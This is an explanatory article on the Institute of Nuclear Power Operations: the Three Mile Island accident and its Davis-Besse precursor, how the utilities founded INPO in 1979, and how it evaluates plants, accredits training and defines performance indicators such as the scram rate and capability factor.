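# The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: how an industry body formed after Three Mile Island worked, and what it shows

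## The Three Mile Island accident and what it exposed

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that American nuclear utilities set up in 1979 to inspect and rate one another's plants. Some people credit it with much of the industry's later safety record and hold it up as a model for AI companies, while others doubt how much of that record was INPO's doing. In 1979 a few dozen utilities, companies that own or operate power plants and sell electricity, ran reactors under licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that also inspects the plants. They formed INPO in response to the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, where a minor mechanical fault on 28 March 1979 grew into the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

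### How a pressurised water reactor stays cool

A nuclear plant makes steam to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from uranium atoms splitting inside thousands of thin metal tubes called fuel rods, which together make up the core. In a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, pumps drive water past the core in a closed loop at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, which keeps the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. The hot water then runs through the steam generators, where it boils water in a second, separate loop. The steam turns the turbine and condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generators as "feedwater". If the feedwater stops, the second loop can no longer carry heat away from the first.

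The pressuriser is a tank connected to the first loop. It holds water with steam above it, and operators control the pressure by heating or cooling the steam. A relief valve at the top opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close when it drops. If the relief valve fails to close, operators can seal the line with a second valve, the block valve.

A scram is a sudden shutdown of a reactor, triggered automatically or by hand. Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments of split atoms go on decaying. This decay heat starts at around 6 per cent of the reactor's running power. In a reactor that produces 2,770 megawatts of heat, about the size of Three Mile Island's, that is about 165 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if water no longer covers it. Much of a plant's safety equipment, including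 emergency cooling pumps, exists to keep the fuel covered. The containment, a gas-tight building around the whole system, is meant to hold in whatever escapes.

The usual measure of a plant's output is its capacity factor, the electricity it produced as a share of what it would have produced at full power all year. A 1,000-megawatt plant could generate 8.76 million megawatt-hours in a year, so one that generated 5.3 million had a capacity factor of about 60 per cent. Scrams and long repairs lower the capacity factor, so it is a rough sign of how well a plant is run. Accident rates are expressed per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Fifty reactors running for two years add up to 100 reactor-years.

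### 28 March 1979

Unit 2 had been in commercial service for three months. Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of the holding company General Public Utilities, operated it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main feedwater pumps stopped at about 4 a.m., and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary loop rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

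A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether an electrical signal to open was reaching the valve. That signal had stopped, but the valve had stayed open. Alarms went off all over the panels while reactor coolant poured out as steam through a valve that nobody in the room knew was open.

The emergency pumps started automatically within minutes. If the crew had left them running, the core would very probably have survived. But the operators had no instrument for the water level over the core, because designers had assumed that the reactor vessel would always be full. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. A rising level there usually means there is plenty of water, but with a leak at the top of the pressuriser it can mean the opposite. As the pressure drops, water elsewhere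 in the loop begins to boil, and the steam pushes the remaining liquid up towards the leak. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. So, about five minutes into the accident, they cut the emergency flow to a trickle.

Over the next hour and a half, the large coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators turned the pumps off to prevent damage. With no coolant circulating and little coming in, the water level sank below the top of the core and the fuel overheated. The crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. By the time anyone understood what had happened and flooded the core, the reactor was beyond repair. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock,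 2010) reports that about half the core melted, which researchers established only years later.

The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the NRC, report that the reactor contained 66 million curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, and that fewer than 20 escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above natural background radiation, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. It also estimates that nobody at the edge of the site could have received as much as 100 millirem above background. Studies that followed the local population for two decades found no rise in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

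None of this was clear that week. A hydrogen bubble had formed in the reactor vessel, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that it might explode and break the containment. Officials contradicted one another in public. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave. About 144,000 people left over five days, far more than the advice covered. NRC staff then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the bubble to burn. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than six hundred cinemas twelve days before the accident. In *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, Walker (2004) concludes that the episode was a severe crisis but not a catastrophe.

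The accident came close to ruining the plant's owner. Workers could not begin removing the wrecked fuel until October 1985 and finished in January 1990. Evaporating the contaminated water took until 1993, and the whole clean-up cost about a billion dollars. The accident hurt other utilities too. One survey afterwards found, for the first time, more Americans against building new reactors than in favour, although most did not want to close the existing ones.

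### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, almost the same thing had happened in Ohio. On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, lost feedwater to one of its two steam generators after a false signal closed a valve. According to the NRC data sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and shut nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the water in the first loop had reached its boiling point, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum. Misled by that level, the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 25 minutes, or 20 by another official account, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve.

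Davis-Besse avoided the same outcome for two reasons. Its crew found the leak much faster than the crew at Three Mile Island later did, and its reactor had been running at only 9.5 per cent of full power, compared with 97 per cent at Three Mile Island, so there was far less decay heat to remove.

Mike Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that night. In an introductory note, the article's editor says the event started almost exactly like the one in Pennsylvania. Having lived through the first event, Derivan has an obvious interest in arguing that the operators followed their training, but the record largely supports him. Crews at two companies saw the same readings and made the same mistake, which points to their training more than to the individuals involved.

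People at both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC saw the danger before the accident. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in an internal memorandum in February 1978 that at full power the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Dunn wanted the company to tell its customers' operators when they must leave the emergency pumps running. Colleagues raised a technical objection, nobody settled it, and the instruction had not gone out by March 1979. At the NRC, a staff member had written in January 1978 that operators might misread the pressuriser level in this way, but the agency did not alert the utilities. The NRC did publish a notice of the Davis-Besse event, headed "Valve malfunctions". It records a fall in pressure from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes and lists the equipment that failed. A utility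 whose relief valves were in good order could easily have read it and taken no action.

### The utilities and their regulator

Most utilities had come to nuclear power as buyers of a finished product. Walker describes how General Electric opened the market in 1963 by offering to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The customer was another subsidiary of General Public Utilities, the parent company of Three Mile Island's operator. The industry called such deals "turnkey" contracts because the customer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric lost money on the plant, as it had expected, and its rival Westinghouse lost money on similar offers, but utilities placed many orders. The country went from six small privately owned nuclear plants in 1962 to about 70 licensed reactors in 1979, many of them far larger.

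Most of the managers who took charge of nuclear plants had made their careers with coal and oil. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that many ran their reactors the same way, keeping the plant on line, fixing things when they broke, and leaving the details to the plant manager. That is reasonable for a coal boiler, where a breakdown costs money but the danger is mostly over once the fire is out. A reactor keeps producing heat after an emergency shutdown, and a neglected valve can matter more than the turbine. Duke Power in the Carolinas was an exception, since it designed and built its own plants and had the engineers to understand them. But no one outside a utility was comparing its management with that of other utilities, so a company could be badly run for years without finding out.

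Training varied just as much. The NRC examined and licensed individual operators, but a candidate could fail the part of the examination on emergency procedures and still pass if their average mark was high enough. Babcock & Wilcox trained Three Mile Island's operators on a simulator whose programming could not reproduce the combination of readings they faced on 28 March. Utilities had to report incidents to the NRC, which received thousands of reports but had no systematic way of searching them for patterns. The utilities also had no routine for telling each other what had gone wrong.

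The NRC was four years old at the time of the accident. Congress had created it by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new agency only regulated it, but inherited the old commission's staff, whose main concern was the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. Walker and Wellock describe such a break as the working assumption about how a reactor would lose its coolant. In 1972 and 1973 the old commission had held 135 days of hearings on whether emergency cooling systems could be relied on in such an accident, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. At Three Mile Island no large pipe broke, and the emergency cooling system worked as designed until operators turned it down.

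Officials also drew confidence from a 1975 government study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979, which would put the chance of a meltdown by then at about one in forty. A single accident cannot refute such an estimate, and the NRC had already withdrawn its full endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident. But the study had also ranked small leaks and human error among the larger sources of risk, and this had done little to change what the NRC examined.

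### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change*, came out in October 1979. The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident if people had not intervened wrongly. It traced the actions of the four men in the control room to shallow training, confusing procedures, a badly laid out control room and the failure of several organisations to learn from Davis-Besse. Metropolitan Edison's training programme had met the NRC's standards, which the commission considered inadequate.

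The commission thought the deeper problem was attitude. After years without a serious accident, people throughout the industry and the NRC had come to believe that reactors were safe enough and that safety was a matter of equipment. The commission judged the NRC, as it then stood, unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety, and added that regulations could do harm once there were so many that a utility put all its effort into satisfying them. Its evidence came mainly from one utility, one manufacturer and one regulator, so it applied its criticism to the rest of the industry only to the extent that these were typical.

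This led the commission to the recommendation that matters most for INPO, which was that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence" because meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety. It asked for independent evaluations of how utilities managed and operated their plants, and for a system to collect, analyse and quickly circulate operating experience from all of them. The utilities had already announced INPO, and the report named it as a body that might do this work.

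The commission meant this to work alongside government regulation. In the same report it called for stricter federal standards and for a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Congress kept the five, but the agency tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning. It also expanded a young programme of resident inspectors until at least two were working full time at every plant. The NRC's list of the major changes after Three Mile Island has twelve entries. One covers both the founding of INPO, which the NRC calls the industry's "policing" group, and the formation of a trade association.

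## How INPO was founded within nine months

The utilities announced INPO on 28 June 1979, three months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it formally opened in December. The NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the fullest early account of the founding. It is the transcript of a public meeting on 11 March 1980 at which INPO's chairman, its president and two other directors briefed the NRC's commissioners. Executives talking to their regulator had good reason to sound eager, so their praise for the industry's spirit is weak evidence. Their figures and the questions they could not yet answer are more useful.

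### From the accident to the opening

William Lee, the president of Duke Power and INPO's first chairman, told the commissioners that the idea took hold in April and May 1979. He said the accident had taught the utilities that compliance was not enough, and that they decided they needed a way to help each other with the human side of safety.

In April the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned utilities, prompted the creation of an oversight committee of eight senior utility executives. John Selby, who ran Consumers Power in Michigan and became one of INPO's directors, described the next steps in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a speech from the time of the Kemeny report. A second committee, under a nuclear trade group called the Atomic Industrial Forum, recommended an institute for plant operations. The oversight committee then appointed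 a steering group led by Lee and by Jack Pfister of the Salt River Project, a public power utility in Arizona.

Four trade groups, representing investor-owned utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and the wider nuclear industry, made the announcement in June. They gave the planning to Chauncey Starr, vice chairman of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' joint research body. In April, EPRI had set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to work out what had physically happened at Three Mile Island, so the new institute could leave questions about equipment to the center's engineers.

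Starr met NRC officials on 17 August, including Roger Mattson, who led the agency's task force on the lessons of the accident. In a memorandum to the NRC's commissioners, *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, Mattson (1979) reported that the planners hoped to have INPO operating by January 1980 with a staff of about 200. It did not yet have a president, a board or a site. The planners still had to persuade about 250 utility chief executives that it would be useful, and were holding regional meetings to do so. Mattson already supported the idea and came away more convinced.

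Robert Loftness (1979) of EPRI sent the draft plan to the NRC's chairman on 5 September. The four-page *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed that INPO set "benchmarks for excellence", evaluate every plant about once a year, accredit training organisations and circulate the lessons of incidents. INPO would help utilities to help themselves without taking over their management.

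The planners wanted a staff of 200: 50 people for evaluations, 40 for training, 40 for developing criteria, 15 for emergency planning, 50 for administration and five in the president's office. They expected an average salary of $27,500 and doubled it to cover benefits, travel, rent and computing. At $55,000 per person, the total came to $11 million a year, which became INPO's budget for 1980.

According to the EPRI Journal (1980), INPO had a board by October, had chosen Atlanta as its location by November, and had a confirmed president by January. The journal's count is nine months from the proposal to a working institute. The time from the accident to the formal opening in December was also about nine months.

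### Before or after the Kemeny report

Accounts differ on whether INPO was founded before the Kemeny Commission's report or in response to it. *Our history*, an institutional account of INPO's origins, says INPO was formally established in December 1979 in response to the commission's recommendations. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article by management consultants, says the utilities incorporated INPO before the report came out.

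The two accounts mostly date different steps. The Kemeny Commission published its report on 31 October, four months after the June announcement. By then INPO had a plan and a board, and the commission called it "recently created". INPO formally opened in December. On 7 December President Carter said that the industry should set safety standards and monitor compliance, and Lee later told the NRC that INPO would do this.

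So the utilities did not found INPO in response to the commission's recommendations, although these gave it a public mandate. The commission may still have made them act faster, because it had been sitting since April and utility executives knew its findings were coming.

### The admiral and the first evaluations

The directors considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral known as Dennis. Wilkinson had studied chemistry, joined the submarine service in the Second World War and been among the first people selected for the Navy's nuclear programme. He worked on the prototype of the first submarine reactor and then became the first captain of USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. When INPO approached him, he had a job in California that, according to Lee, he liked very much.

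Wilkinson brought a method of inspection with him from the nuclear Navy. The staff of its head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, had inspected crews and reactors from the beginning, and Wilkinson had helped to set up formal inspection teams in about 1966. Members might serve for three years, and he had seen how much better a team became with practice. He told the commissioners that nobody ever gets perfect performance, but "if your standard is 90%, you won't get 90%".

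INPO had more trouble finding inspectors than finding an admiral to lead it. In March 1980 it worked from temporary offices north of Atlanta with 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Wilkinson had asked the companies to lend their best operators for as long as they could spare them, and he was interviewing candidates for permanent posts at weekends and at night in the airport. He planned always to have some staff on loan, because an engineer who had spent a year or two inspecting other companies' plants would go home knowing a great deal.

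INPO made its first three pilot evaluations in February, March and April. Wilkinson called them pilots because the teams were not yet fully qualified and were still working out their evaluation criteria. Each team had six to eight people and would spend one or two weeks at a plant.

An incident in Florida gave the new staff more urgent work. On 26 February the Crystal River plant, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like Three Mile Island's, lost power to some of its instruments. The reactor shut down and about 43,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water spilled into the containment. That night the plant's owner asked INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to investigate, and INPO staff were there the next day. The two organizations sent the utility a joint report in March, which it passed on to the NRC and the rest of the industry. The utilities had made no similar effort to investigate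 and share the findings after Davis-Besse.

By July INPO had completed two official evaluations, one in May and one in June. In his letter for INPO (1980), Wilkinson told the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety that the institute had identified 80 areas of plant operation that needed written criteria and had drafted preliminary criteria for 39. It had two evaluation teams but needed eight to visit every plant once a year. It had 67 employees, 19 of them on loan, and still hoped to have 200 by December. A few days earlier, Jack Heltemes (1980), an NRC official, had noted that INPO's own people expected to miss that target.

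### Why the utilities agreed

By 11 March, 54 of the 64 organisations eligible to pay for INPO had done so, others had telephoned to say that the money was coming, and none had refused. The 64 included private companies, public bodies and cooperatives. It was not obvious that they would pay, because the better operators would be paying to improve the worse ones, and all of them would be letting outsiders inspect their plants.

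The best-known explanation, which gave Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* its title, is that utilities share a fate, because an accident at one harms them all. The public and Congress tend to judge nuclear power as a whole, so a company cannot protect itself just by running its own plant well. Its future also depends on the worst operator in the country, which gives it a reason to find out how that operator is doing and press for improvement. The weaker company has a reason to put up with this because it is exposed to everyone else's mistakes too. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which firms agree on a standard of conduct and hold each other to it through peer pressure.

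In April 1979 the NRC ordered all Babcock & Wilcox reactors to shut down for safety modifications, including those of companies that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island. Most did not restart until July. The agency also stopped issuing new licences. According to the EPRI Journal, public support for nuclear power fell from 69 to 46 per cent in one poll. In April a House subcommittee rejected a proposed six-month halt to construction permits, and in December the full House rejected another proposed halt. Selby said that the nuclear option was on trial, "probably for its life". Lee told the commissioners that the utilities now understood their "interdependence".

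Shared fate does not fully explain INPO. A company benefits from safer neighbours whether or not it helps to pay for them, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. And the utilities were already exposed to each other's accidents in 1977, when Davis-Besse nearly had one, but they built nothing like INPO. Three Mile Island made them believe in the danger, and several other things made it easy for them to act.

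The utilities hardly competed with one another. Most sold electricity as regulated monopolies in their own territories, so Duke Power would not lose customers by telling Consumers Power how it organised maintenance. State regulators based prices largely on costs, so a utility could hope to recover its safety spending from its customers. Carter had urged state regulators to allow this promptly, and INPO promised their national association a seat on its advisory council.

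The fees were also small. Each member paid one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor, regardless of size, with an exception for very small plants. A point cost about $39,000 in 1980, so a utility with two reactors on one site owed three points, or about $117,000. The owners of Three Mile Island were spending $24 million a month to replace the electricity from their two idle reactors, and $117,000 would have covered less than four hours of that spending.

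The board was chosen so that no part of the industry would feel left out. Most of its eleven directors came from investor-owned companies, but it also included the manager of a Wisconsin cooperative, the head of power at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and Pfister. Most of the directors were chief executives or other senior managers who could commit their companies' money and staff.

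The industry also feared harsher federal control. The NRC was considering well over 200 new safety requirements, and Lee cited an estimate that one version of the plan would take 13,000 person-years to carry out. He asked the commissioners to set priorities, arguing that so much paperwork would divert the people who kept the plants safe. He also hoped the NRC might one day accept INPO's approval, as it accepted an established engineering code for pressure vessels, and do less checking of its own. John Ahearne, who had replaced Hendrie as the NRC's chairman, answered that the agency had to carry out the law until it formally found that some other mechanism met the law's requirements. Another commissioner, Peter Bradford, warned that industry groups that regulate themselves sometimes end up protecting the "lowest common denominator".

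Worry about either the next accident or the NRC would have been enough to make a utility join INPO. It is hard to tell from the founding documents how much each worry mattered.

### The bill for someone else's accident

Shared fate also has a legal form. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for damage outside a plant, and since 1975 it has required reactor owners to share part of the bill. Private insurance at the site of the accident pays first, currently up to $500 million. If the claims exceed that, the owner of every reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor before a possible surcharge. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the calculation is:

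95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant, although the law caps its payments at about $25 million per reactor each year.

Price-Anderson gives reactor owners a strong reason to support INPO today, but it was probably a minor reason for founding it. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that the utilities founded INPO when they realised what they had signed up to, but the amounts at the time make this hard to believe. In 1979 the maximum payment was $5 million per reactor, or about $350 million from 70 reactors. Three Mile Island's owners were spending roughly $5 million on replacement electricity every six days. The claims from the accident never used up the private insurance, so the other utilities paid nothing. Congress raised the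 maximum to $63 million per reactor only in 1988, when INPO was more than eight years old.

The founders talked much more about the cost of replacement electricity. They were setting up a mutual insurer, later Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover part of this cost after a nuclear accident. Under the terms Lee described in March 1980, a utility would get nothing for the first six months, then $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another year. The total would be about $156 million, for an estimated premium of $1.7 million a year per reactor. Bradford called the six-month wait "a whale of a deductable [sic]". Selby replied that a shorter wait would make the premium too expensive, and that banks would lend to a utility that was expecting insurance money.

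The utilities owned NEIL, so its members might have to pay extra after an accident at any one of them. This is an example of the shared risk Rees describes. An industry representative told the commissioners that he therefore wanted his colleagues to be "just as good as I am".

The planners had meant to turn this into a sanction. In August and again in the autumn of 1979, they expected to insure only utilities that took part in INPO. But the lawyers saw a possible breach of antitrust law, and by March the directors could say only that continued insurance would probably depend in some way on INPO membership. This surprised two commissioners, who had thought the link was much closer. Lee was not concerned about "the size of the stick". He thought a utility's response to INPO's recommendations would affect its ability to raise money, and that this would be motivation enough.

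### How much INPO shows about speed

The utilities opened INPO less than six months after announcing it, and 47 years later it is still inspecting plants. That makes it a reasonable counterexample to the idea that institutions built in a crisis turn out badly, which people often expect because the designers concentrate on the last disaster and have no time to think about anything else. INPO's success shows that speed does not always ruin an institution, but we can't tell from one case how often speed does harm. INPO's founders also had less to invent than one might assume from the dates.

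INPO's planners borrowed heavily from existing organisations. Wilkinson knew how to run inspections from the Navy, which had been doing them for years, and the planners also took advice from people who had worked on safety at NASA and in aviation. Utilities supplied experienced operators. EPRI lent staff for the planning, and its safety centre took on half the work of reviewing the roughly 300 incident reports plants filed each month. The trade associations could already bring the chief executives together, and the oversight committee had collected money from every nuclear utility in 1979. Two members of the Kemeny Commission, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford, added to INPO's credibility by joining its advisory council.

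INPO's task was also narrow. It dealt with how people managed, operated and maintained plants, and how they trained for that work. Lee told the commissioners that INPO did not deal with fire sprinklers, for example. The NRC continued to license reactors and enforce the law, and each utility remained responsible for its own plant. The founders did not have to abolish or absorb any existing organisation. In 2003, by contrast, the US government merged 22 agencies with well over 150,000 employees into the Department of Homeland Security, whose tasks ranged from border control to disaster relief. Federal auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes that year.

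The Navy also set up a safety program quickly, and it has lasted. In 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the Navy had a new certification system called SUBSAFE in place within 54 days, and no submarine certified under it has been lost. Like INPO, SUBSAFE had a limited purpose, to keep water out of the hull and make sure that a crew could recover from flooding. It also drew on experts who already worked in the field. These cases suggest that a fast start is easier when the task is small and the expertise already exists, though two successes picked out afterwards are a weak sample.

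Founding INPO also took much less time than developing its powers. In March 1980 Wilkinson could not say when the training standards would be ready, and the directors had not decided whether an evaluation would end in a grade, a pass or fail, or just a list of things to fix. Wilkinson expected the results to become public until Lee explained that each utility would decide whether to release its own.

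These questions took years to settle. INPO was grading plants by the mid-1980s, and the NRC formally endorsed its accreditation of training programmes in 1985. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, and its former chairman, Zack Pate, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that getting companies to accept reviews by their peers had not been easy either. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, World Nuclear News' account of their testimony, reports that they also described cases from INPO's first 15 years in which it persuaded companies to shut a plant down or delay its start until they had fixed specific safety problems.

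In the summer of 1980, INPO had two evaluation teams, criteria for fewer than half of the areas it meant to inspect, and no agreed penalty for a utility that ignored it. It imposed its first major sanction in 1987, over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

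## How INPO inspects, rates and compares plants

INPO has grown much larger since it opened in 1979. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, puts its staff at 300, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry. Its 22 members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and their fees provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year. That is ten times its 1980 budget, or roughly two and a half times after adjusting for inflation.

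The membership and budget figures come from INPO's description of its own work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO wrote the description for foreign governments and presents its methods in a good light, but also explains in some detail how an evaluation works.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical plant called Millbrook, with a single 1,000-megawatt reactor, is due for a full evaluation. INPO's analysts start with the operating figures that Millbrook reports every month, so they may already know that its pumps have been failing more often than similar pumps elsewhere. INPO also sends observers before the main visit, when the plant is busy, often during a refuelling outage. The reactor is then shut down so that workers can replace part of the fuel and make repairs that are impossible while it is running.

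The full team has about 18 to 25 people. Some work for INPO, some are on loan to it for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are "peers" from other utilities who join only for this visit. INPO expected to use about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025. A peer who supervises maintenance at another utility knows which steps a busy crew is likely to skip, and will take any good ideas from Millbrook back home.

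The team usually spends about two weeks on site, much of it watching people work. It covers operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety. It also looks at matters that involve several departments, such as how the plant plans its work and learns from mistakes, and how its managers lead.

Operating crews work through emergencies on a simulator, a working copy of the control room. Instructors might simulate a relief valve that sticks open while the pressuriser level rises, as at Three Mile Island. Evaluators could then see whether the crew checks other readings before cutting the flow of cooling water, and whether anyone feels able to question the supervisor.

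The team compares what it has seen with INPO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, a set of standards for 15 areas of a plant's work. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, but INPO can also criticise legal practices. If Millbrook's mechanics often worked from memory, for instance, the evaluators would ask why, and might find that the written procedures were out of date and that supervisors rarely visited the job. The team would record the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement".

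At the exit meeting, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive and discusses the plant's safety culture, by which INPO means the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. The plant also receives an INPO rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Team members may add impressions they cannot yet back up with evidence, so that the chief executive can look into a possible problem before it affects the plant. INPO's managers also forecast changes in each area of the plant's work over the next six months.

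INPO expects Millbrook to deal with every area for improvement. The plant's managers write a correction plan, and INPO later checks that they have carried it out. The report and the rating stay private, but if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

### From regular visits to continuous monitoring

Pate, then INPO's president, wrote in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that by 1986 INPO was evaluating each plant about every 15 months, a little less often than planned. INPO had completed 231 evaluations by June of that year.

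INPO now visits each plant about every two years. A full evaluation like Millbrook's also serves as a peer review for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international inspection body that the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident. Two years later the plant has a smaller "continuum site visit", which INPO introduced in 2021. This visit has a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant's performance calls for it.

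Plants have a say in these changes. Kevin Davison, who ran the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, told the Utilities Service Alliance (2019), a group of utilities, that his plant had hosted a trial of an earlier revision. He called it a chance to learn from experienced evaluators and to give INPO's executives feedback on the new process. Plant managers' advice is useful because they know which parts of an inspection waste time, but they also have an interest in making inspections easier to pass.

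Since 2014 INPO has monitored plants continuously between visits. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants and combines plant data with what colleagues have seen on site. The leader sends the managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO compares a plant's current performance with its "sustainability", a judgement about whether its leadership and working habits will keep performance high. A plant with good results but a poor record of finding its own mistakes would still cause concern.

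The results determine how closely INPO watches each plant. Strong plants go into the "monitoring" category and have only routine contact with INPO. Those with some weaknesses go into "augmented monitoring" and need a detailed improvement plan. Plants that pose a higher risk to the industry go into "full monitoring" and get a recovery plan with outside help, and the most serious cases can receive "special focus". Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier that just under 70 per cent of plants were in the lowest category of engagement in January 2026. INPO wants to raise this to 90 per cent by 2030.

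This lets INPO spend more time on weak plants and less on those that rarely need help. But a plant with a good record gets less outside attention, so INPO depends more on the data to detect when the plant starts to decline. INPO also reviews each utility's head office every six years, because decisions there about budgets and staffing can cause problems at a plant.

### Sharing events, accrediting training and sending help

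After the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, a utility could read the NRC's notice and take no action. INPO's programme for sharing operating experience gives utilities much less choice. A plant must send INPO a preliminary record within six working days of discovering an event for the most urgent reports, and has 90 days to send a complete record for routine ones. INPO's staff decide how significant each event is and look for patterns, with help from AI software that tags the reports by topic.

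INPO then publishes its own event reports at four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every plant must act on, and evaluators check on later visits whether those actions worked. Level 3 and 4 reports contain lessons and trends but no recommendations.

In 2016, for example, INPO noticed a rise in events caused by operators' weak basic skills. It issued a Level 1 report, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*, and in 2017 and 2018 made more than 20 visits to watch operators at work and in training. INPO credits the report and visits with a lasting improvement. They may well have helped, but some plants would probably have improved anyway, because INPO acted when results were unusually bad.

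INPO also oversees training, which the Kemeny Commission had found badly lacking. In September 1985 the industry created the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which INPO runs. Pate reported that 61 plants had each promised to submit ten training programmes for accreditation by the end of 1986, 610 in total. By June, 190 had been accredited.

INPO's staff evaluate each programme, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit it. The board draws on 16 to 24 people from the industry, universities and training in other fields, including some nominated by the NRC. Five of them hear each case, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. They can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years.

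Accreditation has a legal role that the INPO rating lacks. Since 1993 an NRC rule has set requirements for training plant staff, and the agency accepts that the board's standards meet them. NRC staff can watch the board at work and join INPO's teams on request. Place called accreditation the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation.

INPO sends help as well as inspectors. It made 102 assistance visits in 1985, all requested by utilities, and today it sometimes suggests a visit itself. Weaker plants get priority. If a plant is struggling with a particular maintenance task, INPO tries to send someone from a plant that does it especially well.

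Some visits address a problem across the industry. The number of serious failures of main generators, which turn the turbine's motion into electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003. Scrams from generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits focused on generators in 2004 and suspended them once performance had improved.

### What the performance indicators measure

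A performance indicator is a number that every plant reports in the same way. INPO began developing its indicators in 1981 and gathered data in more than 40 areas. In 1985, with advice from three outside groups, it chose ten overall indicators, and utilities began reporting them every quarter. The list has changed since, but most of the main measures are still in use.

The scram rate is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, so critical hours are roughly the hours it is running. Dividing by them makes it fair to compare a plant that ran all year with one that was shut down for months. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, explains the figure of 7,000 in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) as a typical plant's critical hours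 in a year. Most American plants now run for more than 8,000 hours a year.

The capability factor shows how much of its possible output a plant was able to produce. It differs from the capacity factor because it leaves out losses beyond the managers' control, such as a request from the grid to reduce power. The formula, as it appears in the Canadian regulator's data sheet, CNSC's *Performance Indicator Data Sheet*, is:

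capability factor = (reference energy − planned losses − unplanned losses) ÷ reference energy × 100

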